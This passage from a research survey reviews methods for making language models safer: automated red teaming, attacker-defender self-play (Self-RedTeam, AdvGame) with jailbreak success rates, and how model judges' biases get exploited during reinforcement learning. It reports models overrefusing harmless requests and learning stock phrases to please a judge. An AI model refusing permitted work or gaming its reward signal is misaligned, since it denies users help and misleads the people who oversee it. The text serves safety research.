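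Gains on code were larger. After training on one set of programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro raised its score on another set from 52.4% to 64.6% by revising its programs. Without this training, revision raised the model's score from 53.7% to 56.7%.

Kumar and colleagues also compared voting with and without revision, using the same amount of compute. Voting among 32 solutions per maths problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each one once before the vote raised it by 10.5 points. They trained the model for only one round of revision, so further rounds may work less well.

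The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have learned part of this skill, since they had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Their record at reviewing finished answers is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 changed many of its right answers to wrong ones on Game of 24, while Gemini Pro changed few on BBEH. These tests compare finished models, so they can't show which part of the training made the difference.

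### Training an attacker and a defender together

Constitutional AI needs requests that make the model fail. People wrote many of the early ones by hand, but another model can also search for them. This kind of red teaming tests a model rather than criticising finished work.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set up the three roles that later work still uses. One model, the attacker, wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. Without special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but the attacker kept exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

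Perez and colleagues trained only the attacker. They suggested that future researchers could train both models together, so that the defender would fix each weakness and the attacker would have to find another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, express this as a game with the objective

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

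Here x is the attacker's request, y is the defender's answer, and r is the judge's score, from −1 to 1. E is the average over many requests and answers. The defender D tries to maximize this average, and the attacker A tries to minimize it. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose a defender scores 0.8 on most requests but gives one a harmful answer that scores −0.9. The attacker does best by sending only that request, which lowers the average to −0.9. The defender can respond by refusing it, which raises the average to 0 because a bare refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores 0. The attacker then has to look for another request with a negative score. If the game reaches a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, no request can score below 0, because the attacker would send any request that did and the defender would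 gain by refusing it.

Liu and colleagues prove this result, but it describes a perfect end point that real training may never reach. It also guarantees safety only as the judge defines it. In their practical system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The system adds other rewards, including one for answering harmless requests, because a defender that faced only harmful requests could win by refusing everything.

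Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of a set of ready-made attacks on Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training the defender on fixed attacks cut it only to 50.5%. On another set, the success rates after the two methods were about equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%. The trained model still answered 96.9% of harmless requests worded to look harmful, compared with 99.2% before training.

Joint training also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. With joint training, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

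The paper's claimed improvements of "up to 95%" come from a test where the attack success rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Against an outside system that plans attacks over several turns of conversation, the rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues against both zero-sum training and using a single model as attacker and defender. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. A single model that has learned to write harmful attacks is likely to be unsafe as a defender. The paper's method, AdvGame, therefore trains separate models with different goals. The attacker succeeds if the defender answers a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one.

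AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one, whereas many systems have the judge score each answer separately. The table shows how often three sets of attacks got a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, so lower rates are better.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the public release | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
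| AdvGame with a judge that scores answers singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame with an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Most of the defender's improvement doesn't depend on the attacker getting better. On WildJailbreak, training against an attacker that had learned only the required format cut the success rate of attacks on the defender from 69.6% to 16.6%, and training against an improving attacker cut it by another eight points. The kind of judge mattered more than the attacker's improvement, since scoring answers one at a time raised the rate by 22 points.

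The safer models also refused more harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 94.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, but an AdvGame version of Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%. Three automated attacks that adapt to the model they target still succeeded against the AdvGame version of Qwen in 7% to 25% of cases, compared with 45% to 62% for the original.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

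SCoRe trains on problems with an answer key, so a model can't earn a reward by making a wrong answer look right. Constitutional AI and the attacker-defender games depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong in a consistent way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human ratings, which are often noisy but have little bias, with a model's ratings, which are consistent but may have a strong bias.

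Consistent errors do more damage in training than random ones. If tired raters sometimes pick the worse of two answers at random, their errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if a model judge slightly prefers answers that end with a comforting sentence, its errors add up, and reinforcement learning makes such sentences more common whether or not they help anyone.

Bai and colleagues saw something very similar. When they trained the model for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. They reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using many principles instead of one.

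When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it assigned almost all the probability to one answer. The researchers therefore capped its recorded preference at 60 to 40, which made the trained model's answers less extreme.

A rising score during training can hide this kind of failure. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, both the attacker and the defender appeared to do better. But the defender did worse on the separate safety tests and on a test of general helpfulness. The training scores from the two methods were not comparable because they came from different judges, but a developer who looked only at those scores could have chosen the worse model.

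In an attacker-defender game, the judge's misses affect both sides. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, it rewards the defender for giving that answer and gives the attacker no reason to look for more like it. Perez and colleagues warn that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation, so a defender could beat every attack in training and still have a class of faults that nobody looked for.

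Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam had only learned to score well with one particular judge. They trained a second version with a different judge and scored it with the original one, and it did better than the first version on 8 of 11 measures. The improvements also held up against outside attacks judged by other models, and on tests with their own labels. These results make it unlikely that the system exploited a quirk of one judge. The judges could well share a fault, though, because Goel and colleagues found that different models make similar mistakes.

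Errors could also grow if each new model judged the training of the next. If a judge slightly preferred comforting sentences, they would become more common in the next model's answers, and a judge built from that model might prefer them more strongly. None of these experiments tested this effect over many generations. The attacker-defender games kept the same judge throughout, and Bai and colleagues only proposed updating their reward model automatically with new feedback from models. DeepSeekMath-V2 came closer, since models supplied all the labels for its last two rounds of training.

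Bai and colleagues warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that people have not observed closely. Their reward model had reinforced stock phrases that anyone would have noticed after reading a few dozen of the overtrained model's answers.
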